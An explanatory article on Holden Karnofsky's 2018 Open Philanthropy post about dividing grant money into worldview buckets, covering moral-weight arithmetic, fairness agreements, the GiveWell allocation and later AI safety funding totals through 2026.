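# Holden Karnofsky's 2018 "Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy" and its worldview buckets

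## Why Open Philanthropy gave up on a single measure of good, 2016 to 2018

In *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, a blog post of 26 January 2018, Holden Karnofsky explained how his organisation would divide its money between causes that have no obvious common scale. Open Philanthropy made grants in areas including AI risk, pandemics, farm animals, criminal justice and global health. Karnofsky argued that it should stop trying to rank all its grants by one measure of good done per dollar. He proposed instead to split the capital into "buckets" and spend each by the standard of a different worldview, his term for a set of highly debatable beliefs about values, facts and method that favours a certain kind of giving. The proposal built on worldview diversification, the idea in his December 2016 essay that a large funder should put substantial money behind each worldview it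 finds plausible, not only its best guess.

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 after working together at a hedge fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, went to GiveWell for advice in 2011, when they were launching their foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell and Good Ventures set up a joint project, GiveWell Labs, which became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that it was giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year in early 2018. Tuna and Moskovitz, its main funders, made the final decisions on how to divide the money. Karnofsky helped to run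 the organisation until July 2023 and left in April 2024. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credited him with worldview diversification and with leading the organisation to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks, threats that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently damage its prospects.

### Hens, malaria nets and the best guess

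*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) compares two kinds of giving. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies give up eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. For a donor who values a hen-year as much as a human year, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. For a donor who values humans a hundred times as much as hens, they still do about 100 times as much good. For a donor who thinks that chickens do not suffer in any way that matters morally, they do no good at all. The two options do equal good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky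 thought it unlikely that the right ratio would fall in the narrow range around that figure.

Karnofsky took seriously the argument that a funder should put all its money into the worldview with the best expected results. He noted that if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it the best bet. Investors diversify because losing everything would bankrupt them, but a foundation whose grants achieve nothing loses only the good those grants could have done. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to be risk neutral, meaning it cared about the expected amount of good and not about how widely the outcomes might vary.

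He replied largely by appealing to diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year would fund the best opportunities, and ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder could split its money evenly among ten worldviews, giving each enough to fund its best opportunities. If the best worldview then produced 5 units of good and the other nine produced 1 each, the total would be 14. Giving all the money to the best worldview would produce only twice 5, or 10.

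The result depends heavily on that factor of 5. If the best worldview is *k* times as good as each of the others, spreading yields *k* + 9 and concentrating yields 2*k*, so concentrating does more good when *k* exceeds 9. At *k* = 100, the totals are 109 and 200. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If ten times the money did five times the good rather than twice, concentrating would do more good once *k* exceeded 2.25.

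A funder can also divide the money unevenly. If returns fall off at the same rate at every scale, the best division in Karnofsky's example gives the leading worldview ten times as much as each of the others, a little over half of the total, and yields about 15.7 units. With *k* at 100, the same rule leaves the other nine worldviews roughly 1% of the money between them. Diminishing returns can justify token funding for many causes under almost any assumptions, but substantial budgets only where the worldviews are fairly close in value.

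Karnofsky accepted this limit, and wrote that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He thought the gaps were smaller. Once he allowed for doubts about his whole way of modelling expected value, he tended to see the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He also pointed out that hidden mistakes are a reason to spread money across worldviews. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. A funder who spreads the money is sure to fund the valuable one and gets at least 1,008 units, while a funder who backs the apparent favourite gets about 208 on average. Still, the ballpark claim fits poorly with his own hen example, in which helping hens is 100 times the better buy even for someone who gives them a hundredth of a human's weight.

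His second argument needs no ranking. He imagined the worldviews as people with different values, which no amount of learning would change, negotiating before any of them knows how much money each will have. Karnofsky called this a kind of "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's device for choosing fair rules. Such people might agree that whoever ends up vastly richer will fund the others' favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If a tenth of the money does half the good, the rich party loses at most half of what it could have achieved, and each of the others gains far more than it could have managed alone. The deal is attractive between people, but it is less clear that a single undecided funder owes anything to the opinions it is undecided between. The argument is strongest where the disagreement is about values rather than facts that someone might one day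 establish. In 2018 Karnofsky developed it into what he called fairness agreements.

Karnofsky thought worldview diversification made no sense for a person who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. He left open how much money each worldview should get. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy roughly compared its grants with cash transfers to poor households. He gave up this shared benchmark in 2018.

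### Three worldviews on one scale

By then Open Philanthropy expected to increase its giving a great deal and needed budgets for each cause. Karnofsky reduced the field to two disagreements, one about the moral weight of animals and one about the weight of the distant future, and ended up with three main worldviews:

- **Longtermist** (he spelled it "long-termist"). People who hold this worldview judge grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. Karnofsky took it to combine a moral claim with an attitude to evidence. The moral claim is that it matters a fair amount whether a happy person comes to exist who otherwise would not have, at least 1% as much as lifting an existing person from low to high well-being. The attitude is a willingness to act on estimates about the far future.
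- **Near-termist human-centric**. Here the test is how much a grant improves human lives over roughly the next 50 years. Animals in effect count for nothing.
- **Near-termist animal-inclusive**. The time span is the same, but most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help cheaply count for at least 1% as much as a human.

Longtermists, too, can disagree about animals, but Karnofsky thought this made little practical difference, because improving the odds that civilisation becomes "highly enlightened, empowered, and robust" would serve both sides' goals. Open Philanthropy later replaced the term "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing". Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that the old term had given the false impression that this work placed no value on future generations.

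Karnofsky was not a convinced longtermist. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 post he reported a strong intuition that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than raising the odds that many happy people exist in the future. This is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. But his view had shifted, and he now put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would come to think preventing extinction worth at least a trillion times more than a count of the lives saved today would suggest. He gave similar odds that a civilisation which survived the next few hundred years would become extremely large, overwhelmingly good and much harder to destroy. He was also influenced by the people he considered most thoughtful about effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with given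 resources, who leaned disproportionately towards longtermism.

Under what Karnofsky called the default approach, a funder chooses one measure for all grants, estimates how each cause performs on it, and funds the best. Even a doubtful funder who sees only a 10% chance of a trillionfold difference is left with an expected difference of a hundred billionfold, so almost any longtermist grant with a detectable effect on the odds of extinction would beat almost anything else. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), a conference interview, he described the same pattern for both disagreements. Nobody knows how many people will live in the future or how much a chicken's experience is worth, and whichever number a funder picks "ends up taking over the whole model". A funder choosing between chickens and global health charities would give chickens all the money if a chicken's experience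 counted 1% as much as a human's, and none if it counted 0.001% as much.

A defender of the default approach could answer that this is what the best estimate implies. Karnofsky raised four objections, which do not all depend on the same premises.

### The choice of unit

The most philosophical of the four is that two moral views may share no unit of value. Karnofsky illustrated it with a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. If the funder uses the human as the unit, a chicken has an expected weight of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%. Two hundred chickens then count as much as one human, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that helps 1,000 humans, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens is worse.

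If the chicken is the unit instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the human-centric view. The expected value of a human is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000,000, or about 500 million chickens, so one human is worth more than the 300,000 chickens. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations. With the human as the unit, even a 10% chance that the animal-inclusive view is right probably directs a great deal of near-term money to animals, whereas a 10% chance that the human-centric view is right has almost the same effect as certainty when the chicken is the unit. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for preferring it.

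The reversal happens because the average of a ratio's inverse is generally not the inverse of its average, as Michael St. Jules pointed out in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024). The expected ratio of chicken to human moral weight is 0.005, but the expected ratio of human to chicken is enormous rather than 200, because one of its possible values is enormous. The writer Brian Tomasik had earlier found the same problem in a milder case. Someone who is unsure whether two elephants matter twice as much as one human or half as much can average 2 and ½ to get 1.25 in favour of the elephants, or average the inverse ratios to get 1.25 in favour of the human.

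St. Jules had been very sceptical of such comparisons until late 2023, but came to think that the human unit is usually the right one. People know from their own experience how bad suffering is. Learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion does not make a headache any better or worse, so the value of human experience can stay fixed while estimates for other animals change. The chicken is also a bad unit because its true weight might be zero, which would make it impossible to divide by. He acknowledged that using the human unit leaves some uncertainty unresolved, because a person can also be unsure how pain compares with, say, a frustrated wish, and then there are several possible human units.

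*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, a defence of the moral weights that the research group Rethink Priorities estimated for farm animals, relies on a similar distinction. The estimates assume hedonism, the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, but leave open which features of an animal's brain or behaviour indicate how much it can feel. A fixed human unit can handle this uncertainty because it is about facts. Uncertainty between moral theories is harder to handle. Tomasik held that the theories' numbers have no common unit, while the post's author thought that theories which are not too different could still be calibrated against each other.

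Karnofsky had made much the same distinction in a footnote. He saw no evidence that could justify high confidence that animals lack consciousness, and he thought the default approach would suit uncertainty on that point. His objection concerned people who give animals no weight for other reasons, such as a belief in special obligations to fellow humans. So the choice-of-unit problem does rest on moral philosophy, and it covers less of the dispute about chickens than one might first think from the arithmetic. The problem seems more serious for the longtermist question, because both sides can agree on what a good life feels like and still disagree about whether it matters that such a life comes to exist. An appeal to human experience does little to resolve that disagreement.

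### Doubts about method, and the cost of a single bet

Some people hold the human-centric view for a different reason. They may have no theory about chickens, but they distrust anyone who guesses a moral weight in near-total ignorance and then reorganises a fortune around it. They prefer to stay with conventional judgements. The default approach handles their distrust by assigning a probability and a moral weight and accepting whatever follows, which is the procedure they object to. Karnofsky called this "question-begging". He made the same complaint about the far future, where a donor may think that speculation has a poor record. Such a donor cannot express that doubt by discounting the estimate, since a 99% discount on a trillion still leaves ten billion.

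The inputs were weak. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's long 2017 report on which beings deserve moral concern, was not comfortable releasing even his roughest guesses at the relative weights of different species. The objection to relying on such guesses would stand even if every question in moral philosophy were settled. Two people could agree exactly on how much a given amount of pain matters and still disagree about whether to stake hundreds of millions of dollars on a guess about how much pain a hen feels. This does not show that distrusting such guesses is right, and Karnofsky admitted that he knew of no method that would be fair to both the possibility that it is right and the possibility that it is wrong.

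Karnofsky also had a practical objection. Open Philanthropy wanted to become an authority on effective giving and to influence many other donors. He expected a strict default approach to put all or nearly all of its money into animal welfare if it set aside the far future, and into longtermist causes if it did not. Few organisations worked on animal welfare with cost-effectiveness in mind, and a funder that backed only them would tie its general message to the peculiarities of a very small field. Most of a purely longtermist funder's effects would be invisible or would matter only in very unlikely events, so it could hardly learn from its results or build a record that others could check. Working in several fields also trained staff in causes that might look better later. At EA Global, Karnofsky said that he could imagine committing entirely to one cause in 30 years or so, but not soon.

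These reasons are persuasive for a young organisation with a public mission. They are weaker as an argument against a common measure, because influencing other donors and being able to change course are also ways of doing more good, and someone who ranked grants on a single scale could try to count them. Karnofsky's practical points are therefore objections to a crude version of the default approach that considers only the direct effects of each grant. They also become less persuasive as an organisation ages and its views settle.

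### Outlier opportunities

The remaining objection rests on an example in Open Philanthropy's post, in which a funder has $100 million to divide between campaigns for cage-free eggs and GiveWell's top charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and the charities improve one human year by an equivalent amount for $500. If a chicken counts for 0.5% as much as a human, a dollar for the campaigns does as much good as improving 5 human years, while a dollar for the charities improves 0.002. The campaigns are therefore 2,500 times as cost-effective, and there are enough of them to use the whole $100 million.

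Then a rare chance turns up that nobody else will fund: for $1 million, the funder could improve 2 million human years, perhaps by paying for a promising treatment for a rare disease. At 2 human years per dollar, this is 1,000 times better than the usual human-centric grant. It is still only 40% as good as the campaigns, so a funder who follows the default approach turns it down. Karnofsky thought there was "a strong intuitive case" for taking it, at a loss of 1% of the money for hens. He proposed that when two worldviews are both highly plausible, a funder should accept a modest and ordinary loss by the standard of one in order to do an unusual amount of good by the standard of the other.

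How convincing this is depends on whether the 0.5% can be trusted. If it is a sound exchange rate, the funder has given up the equivalent of 5 million human years to gain 2 million, and calling the loss ordinary does not make it smaller. If the figure comes from an arbitrary unit, or is one nobody should trust, the refusal looks foolish. Much of the principle's force therefore comes from the objections about units and method. Karnofsky said that some version of it might follow from the lack of a common unit, but he wanted to state it separately because people might accept it while rejecting any particular argument for it. Taken only as a moral intuition about what a torn funder ought to do, it will not persuade anyone who does not share it.

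He thought it mattered even more between longtermists and near-termists, since the possible value of the far future is so large that ranking grants by longtermist standards would mean passing over even extraordinary chances to help people now. He was unsure how to apply it. He suggested that the first money spent under any worldview may often be an outlier, because it pays for staff, a proper search and the best grants in the field, but he called this highly debatable in any specific case.

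## How the 2018 post proposed to divide the money

Karnofsky had given up on ranking all grants by one measure, so he needed another way to set the size of each bucket. Open Philanthropy's 2018 post starts from a crude division and lists several reasons to change it, but gives no formula for setting the sizes. It also offers a few figures that Karnofsky thought likely to hold for the next one to five years.

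### From an even split to weighted shares

A crude way to divide the money is to split it evenly. In the dispute about animals, half would go to the human-centric worldview and half to the animal-inclusive one. Karnofsky called this "blunt and unprincipled" and suspected that people find it appealing for misleading reasons. But it avoids most of the problems he saw in using a single measure, and it lets each bucket fund its own outlier opportunities.

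The result of an even split also depends on how one counts the worldviews. Karnofsky began with four, because longtermists and near-termists can each be animal-inclusive or human-centric. Four equal shares would give longtermists half of the money. He then merged the two longtermist worldviews, which would reduce their combined share to a third without any change in what longtermists believe.

Weighting worldviews by credence, the probability a person gives to a view being right, removes this problem because merging two worldviews adds their credences together. Karnofsky suggested making each share roughly proportional to the chance that one would endorse the worldview after long reflection. A funder with credences of 50%, 30% and 20% would divide $100 million into $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. He expected these probabilities to be subjective, and planned reports on population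 ethics and the possible size of future civilisation to inform them.

Dividing money by credence alone ignores how much good each worldview's grants would do if that worldview were right. Karnofsky imagined a funder with 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, where B's opportunities, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A is right. Credence alone would give B a fifth of the money. But the expected value of a dollar is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 for B, or 250 times as much. Even if returns diminish so that ten times the money does only twice as much good, as Karnofsky had guessed in 2016, the division with the highest expected value gives A only about one dollar in 2,700.

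Karnofsky wanted a compromise that would give B somewhere between a fifth and nearly all of the money, but he did not specify the share. A simple average of the two answers would give B about 60%, but weighting one answer nine times as heavily as the other would be equally consistent with the post.

The figure of 1,000 also makes sense only if there is a common unit of value, which Karnofsky had just argued might not exist. He acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that he was unsure how far the lack of a common unit extends and that this was one reason to expect a result somewhere in between. This position is coherent, because if A and B can be compared, expected value is a reasonable guide, and if they cannot, the 1,000 is meaningless and credence is the best guide left. But to choose a point in between, a funder would need at least a rough probability that the comparison makes sense,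 and the post does not give one.

### Deals that nobody signed

Karnofsky's next adjustment develops his 2016 idea of worldviews that bargain with each other. In his new example, longtermists and near-termists agree to move money between their buckets as they learn more about the risk that civilisation will permanently collapse in the next 100 years. Money moves to the longtermist buckets if the risk seems to go above X%, and to the near-termist ones if it seems to go below Y%. He left X and Y open, but thought some pair of values would leave both sides better off in expectation.

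In an invented example, each side has $100 million, and the risk is equally likely to turn out high or low. A longtermist dollar does three units of good if the risk is high and one if it is low, while a near-termist dollar does one unit either way. Without a deal, the longtermists expect 200 million units and the near-termists 100 million. If the near-termists promise the longtermists $50 million if the risk is high, in return for $60 million if it is low, the longtermists expect 245 million units and the near-termists 105 million. Diminishing returns would reduce these gains, because each side's budget would now vary widely with the risk, but would not necessarily eliminate them.

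A fairness agreement applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical deal. The funder asks what the worldviews would have agreed to before anyone knew which causes were important, neglected and tractable, and then applies those terms using what is known today. Longtermists get more if the risks to civilisation are larger than one would have expected before looking into them. Karnofsky thought longtermists would do well by this test because, if he was right about advanced AI, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, and few other philanthropists were trying to.

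He mentioned several other methods that might help to work out such agreements:

- **Minimax relative concession.** Each side compares what it gives up with the most it could have hoped to gain. The funder picks the division in which the largest of these proportional sacrifices is as small as possible.
- **Variance normalisation.** The funder rescales each worldview's scores for the available options so that they all have the same spread, and then adds them up. Multiplying every longtermist score by a trillion would make no difference.
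- **Correcting for other donors.** If two worldviews seem equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy already follows one of them, the funder gives more to the other.

These methods can disagree, and they overlap with the earlier adjustments. Karnofsky noted that the allowance for value at stake could take the form of a fairness agreement. A funder who applied both separately might favor longtermists twice for the same reason, the enormous number of people who could live in the future.

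The harder problem is deciding when the imagined deal takes place. If the parties met in 1900, few people would have predicted that farms would keep billions of chickens in factory conditions, so someone representing animals could claim a larger share today because the need is surprisingly great. If they met in 2010, they would already have known about factory farms. The representative could still argue that campaigns to free hens from cages had turned out to be surprisingly cheap, but that is a different claim and might justify a different sum.

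The results are stranger if the parties make their deal much earlier, before they know how big the universe is. In Ajeya Cotra's *AMA* (2021), an online session in which the Open Philanthropy researcher answered readers' questions, one reader asked about her argument that a longtermist would have traded away influence in most possible universes for more influence in ever larger ones. Suppose the universe has size 1 with probability 1/2, size 2 with probability 1/4, size 4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected size, so the total is infinite. However large the actual universe is, possible universes up to its size add a finite amount to that total, while larger ones add an infinite amount. A longtermist who cared only about expected value would therefore have traded away her influence in a universe like this one for more in the larger ones. Enforcing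 that deal would leave longtermists with almost nothing, the opposite of what Karnofsky expected.

Cotra agreed that the argument works only if the expected size is infinite. A funder can reject that assumption, or can start from a recent date, such as the year it began making grants, and reward whichever worldview has done better than its staff expected at the time. The second option is workable, but it makes a budget's size depend on what a few people believed in a particular year. Fairness agreements seem more useful for adjusting a budget when something surprising happens than for setting it initially. Cotra thought them closely related to variance normalisation, which also needs an agreed set of options before anyone can calculate the spread.

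Real deals avoid the problem of the imaginary date, but someone has to enforce them. The agreement about X% and Y% is a wager, and whoever loses it may not want to pay. A borrower may not want to repay a loan either. Longtermists might ask to borrow from the global health budget for ten years, arguing that the years before advanced AI matter most and that poor people will still need help afterwards. If a dangerous new pathogen appears just as the loan falls due, longtermists may sincerely believe that keeping the money would do far more good than repaying it. If the two sides were independent donors, the lender could do little to get the money back.

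A single funder can make the longtermist bucket repay its loan, but it can also cancel the debt because it controls both buckets. It might become more confident in longtermism during the ten years of the loan, perhaps because the borrowed money achieved so much. The near-termist bucket could then be repaid and still lose more than the loan's value when the funder next divided the capital. The 2018 post describes no record of debts between buckets. Without one, a deal is mainly a way for the funder to explain a transfer it has already decided to make. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere accepted that trading could probably fix the inconsistencies he saw between separate budgets, but regarded such fixes as "hacks".

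### Money set aside for practical reasons

The post also proposed some spending that might not be justified under any of the three main worldviews by its direct effects alone. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and for policy, for at least the next five years or so.

Karnofsky based the minimum for science on conversations with scientific advisers. He wanted Open Philanthropy to attract top scientists as advisers, recognise promising work in the life sciences quickly, and fund some breakthrough basic research. He thought this required a large and varied programme, which would be useful to every worldview and help win over new donors. The new minimum was a substantial increase on 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended just over $30 million in scientific grants, according to its *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*.

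The reasoning about policy was similar. Karnofsky estimated that in some causes a funder must spend about $20 million a year to become a "major player" who can attract the best staff and grantees. He wanted to keep up the existing spending on criminal justice reform for at least several more years, partly because its aims were relatively near-term and Open Philanthropy could learn from the results. He considered a separate allocation for causes that produce results quickly, but decided that criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare probably already met this need.

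A grant could count towards one of these minimums and also serve the goals of another bucket. Research on pandemics could count towards the scientific budget and also serve longtermist goals, and Open Philanthropy had already invested in Impossible Foods, a maker of meat substitutes, mainly to help animals. How much money the minimums took from the main worldviews therefore depended on how far the grants overlapped, which Karnofsky did not estimate. Cotra wrote that by early 2021 Open Philanthropy was setting its basic science budget within the near-termist bucket, because it saw better health and welfare over the next several decades as the main reason to fund this work. The programme then had to compete with other near-termist grants.

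Karnofsky used the term "straightforward charity" for giving that is clearly driven by a desire to help less fortunate people and that relies on reasonably simple estimates, without exotic claims or a high risk of self-deception. The near-termist human-centric bucket would not necessarily fund this kind of giving, because someone who cares only about the next 50 years of human life might still conclude that the best grants are strange and hard to explain. They might even choose to work on global catastrophic risks.

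Karnofsky admitted that he had no fully satisfying argument for this bucket. He said that he trusts people more when they make real sacrifices for obviously good causes, and that before he was so immersed in worries about AI, he would have distrusted a funder who made none. Open Philanthropy's other board members generally did not share this reasoning, but agreed that the bucket was important. They were more likely to worry about self-deception, since many of the organisation's causes had become very ambitious.

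Karnofsky wanted the allocation to straightforward charity to be large enough to show a serious and costly commitment. He thought less than 1% of the capital would clearly be too little, and more than half would be too much if other grants seemed likely to do far more good. He settled on about 10%. His reasons support a figure between those limits, but they do not favour 10% over 5% or 20%. If the other buckets gave that much to straightforward charity anyway, Open Philanthropy would add nothing.

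### How 10% became $75 million

In practice, straightforward charity meant GiveWell's recommended charities. Open Philanthropy split the 10% into two parts of 5% each to turn a share of all its capital into a sum for 2017.

One part was 5% of whatever Open Philanthropy gave away in a given year. Karnofsky wanted the organisation to show its commitment every year rather than rely on past donations. The other part was a flexible pot containing 5% of all available capital, which GiveWell's recommended charities could receive quickly or slowly, whichever would do more good. Open Philanthropy offered GiveWell a range of speeds for 2017, from one that would empty the pot in five years to one that would take more than 50. GiveWell chose a speed near the fast end. It thought the benefits of giving early outweighed the likely investment returns, but wanted to keep some money in case it found much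 better opportunities later.

Open Philanthropy added the two amounts and subtracted what it had already set aside for GiveWell's running costs and Incubation Grants. It then checked that the result was not too far from the previous year's giving and rounded it to $75 million.

How quickly GiveWell chooses to spend the flexible pot could affect the grant in any single year more than the percentage Karnofsky argued for. The post does not give the intermediate sums, but they can be worked out for a hypothetical foundation that has $10 billion and gives away $200 million a year. The annual part comes to $10 million. The flexible pot holds $500 million, which, ignoring investment returns, provides $100 million a year if it lasts five years and $10 million a year if it lasts 50. The yearly total is therefore $110 million or $20 million, with the same 10% commitment in both cases.

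GiveWell's *Our recommendation to Good Ventures* (2018) describes the same two buckets and recommends giving $64 million that year, a pace that would empty the flexible pot within 14 years. GiveWell weighed the likelihood that good opportunities in global health would become scarcer as the world grew richer against the chance that its own researchers would find better ones, for example in policy advocacy.

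Open Philanthropy soon replaced the 10% rule with explicit spending levels, starting with $300 million for 2021. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) explains that Open Philanthropy had planned on around 10% but had also wanted, in principle, to fund everything GiveWell found above a certain level of cost-effectiveness. The combination made it hard for GiveWell to plan. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, annual support later returned to $100 million, partly because the organisation now required more good per dollar from its global health grants.

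### A separate bar for each bucket

The buckets also replaced cash transfers as the benchmark. Under the old benchmark, Open Philanthropy looked for at least $100 of economic benefit per dollar spent on work that mainly helped Americans, because it assumed that money is worth roughly 100 times as much to the very poor.

Karnofsky was already having trouble applying the test by the end of 2016. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016), he asked how much good the last dollar of the fortune would eventually do, since any grant made today should do more good than that. He imagined four independent ways in which Open Philanthropy might discover a use for billions of dollars that was five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, such as a change of mind about animals or the far future. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9⁴, or about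 34%. Even if the saved money did no good in the other 66% of cases, it would do about 1.7 times as much good on average as a gift to those charities today. But he had little confidence in this estimate, and found it of little use for deciding on particular grants because so much depended on questions he could not answer.

The 2018 post therefore gave each bucket its own last dollar, the least valuable grant Open Philanthropy expected to make from that bucket. Staff would approve a longtermist grant if it was better, by longtermist standards, than the last longtermist grant they would otherwise make, without having to compare it with malaria nets. Such a bar can move, as it did in 2019, when Open Philanthropy raised its bar for new global health programmes from 100 to about 1,000, on a scale where giving cash to the very poor scores about 100. It did so because it now expected to find enough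 grants as good as the unfunded work of GiveWell's top charities. The longtermist bar was harder to set. In early 2021, Cotra was still trying to estimate how much the last longtermist dollar would reduce existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects.

Karnofsky also wanted budgets to change slowly. The specialists in each field knew their own grants well but little about the alternatives in other fields, so he preferred to give them fairly stable budgets and leave most of the choices to them. If the ideal budget for a cause fell, Open Philanthropy would reduce it over several years. In 2016, Karnofsky had pointed out that changing his mind about the last dollar could change the ideal donation to GiveWell's charities by more than $100 million a year, and he did not want grantees to suffer each time that happened. With slow change, however, actual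 budgets may differ from the funder's current judgement for years.

To decide the overall division, interested staff would each write down their preferred shares and discuss their disagreements. Karnofsky suggested a shared spreadsheet for people's credences and the fairness agreements they favoured, so that everyone could see the median result. Staff would revise these figures repeatedly as giving grew towards its peak, which he thought could be ten or more years away. The results would only be advice to Tuna and Moskovitz, who could follow their own preferences where the analysis gave no clear answer. In a 2020 computer model of giving to GiveWell's charities, a range of spending levels came out almost equally good. Karnofsky (2020) explained in *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that Open Philanthropy chose $100 million, a round number at the top of the range, because the two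 funders preferred to spend faster.

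## What AI safety received, 2018 to 2026

Karnofsky left most of the bucket sizes open in his 2018 post, but he wrote that Open Philanthropy was "reasonably likely" to recommend spending more than half of all available capital on the long-term future. Besides AI, that money could fund work on pandemics, preventing war between major powers, improving how governments make decisions about new technology, and longtermist projects within effective altruism.

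His reasons were largely the ones that favoured longtermists in fairness agreements: few other philanthropists funded this work, and the timing seemed unusual. In the EA Global interview, he defended the second point by saying that the world economy had grown at its modern pace for only about ten generations, a tiny part of human history, and that advanced AI might make growth much faster still or cause a catastrophe. Humanity also now had several ways of wiping itself out, compared with almost none a century earlier. He thought people might be living through the most important hundred years in history.

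The forecast relied heavily on this claim about timing, because Karnofsky still doubted the moral view that most favours longtermism. If advanced AI turned out to be far away, the case for giving long-term causes an unusually large share would be much weaker.

### Six years to a decision

In the year after the post, Open Philanthropy hoped to publish reviews of population ethics and of how large a future civilisation might be, and to study the literature on moral uncertainty. It also planned to complete a first round of the allocation exercise and reach a working guess about the size of each bucket.

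A year later, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported a more modest decision to keep most budgets steady and hold more money in reserve until the organisation was more confident about its priorities. He also announced a team for "worldview investigations", which would examine the debatable beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes. The work was harder than he expected, because each question drew on several academic fields and the analysts could not become experts in all of them. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reported that the team had narrowed its work to whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Karnofsky repeated the 50% forecast, and Open Philanthropy still needed a plan for dividing its capital.

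The AI reports did appear. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and Cotra's and Tom Davidson's forecasts of advanced AI. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* added a report by Davidson on whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth and a draft by Carlsmith on the danger of AI systems that seek power. Neither list included the promised review of population ethics. Open Philanthropy had published much less on the moral part of the case for longtermism than on the factual part, which it had spent years studying.

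Open Philanthropy reconsidered how to divide its money at the end of 2022, after its funders had lost almost half their available assets. Alexander Berger, who became co-chief executive in 2021 and sole chief executive in 2023, announced the result in March 2024 in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Open Philanthropy would try to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found enough good grants, and it planned to revisit the decision before the end of 2026. Berger's explanation dealt mainly with the funders' assets, the loss of another large donor and the progress of AI, whereas the 2018 staff exercise would have compared people's credences in each worldview.

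### From $40 million to $1 billion

In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million in grants to reduce risks from advanced AI. This included a single $30 million grant to OpenAI and $6.5 million for technical safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two university groups. AI received about 17% of the roughly $230 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that year. AI, biosecurity, effective altruism and other catastrophic risks together received about 31%.

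The annual reviews for 2018 to 2023 mention large AI grants but give no yearly total. Yearly totals would also be uneven, because some grants paid for several years of work. For example, Karnofsky noted in the 2018 review that the largest AI grant of that year set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and covered its first five years.

The overall split of funding is a better guide to this period. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger wrote that about 30% of all funding through 2022 had gone to longtermist areas and 70% to global health and wellbeing. The totals in the reviews for 2017 to 2022 add up to at least $1.85 billion. If the same ratio held for those six years, longtermist causes together received about $550 million, roughly half of what Coefficient Giving later expected to commit to AI in 2026 alone.

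| Year | AI | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations | All giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $40m | about $15m | about $90m | about $230m |
| 2018 | – | – | about $70m | over $170m |
| 2019 | – | – | – | over $200m |
| 2020 | – | – | $100m | over $200m |
| 2021 | – | – | $300m | over $400m |
| 2022 | – | – | $350m | over $650m |
| 2023 | – | – | – | over $750m |
| 2024 | $168m | $30m | $87m | roughly $670m (implied) |
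| 2025 | $351m | $65m | – | over $1bn |
| 2026 | over $1bn (expected) | over $150m (part of year) | $175m, then a $1bn commitment | – |

The AI figures from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people to work on the problem). In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

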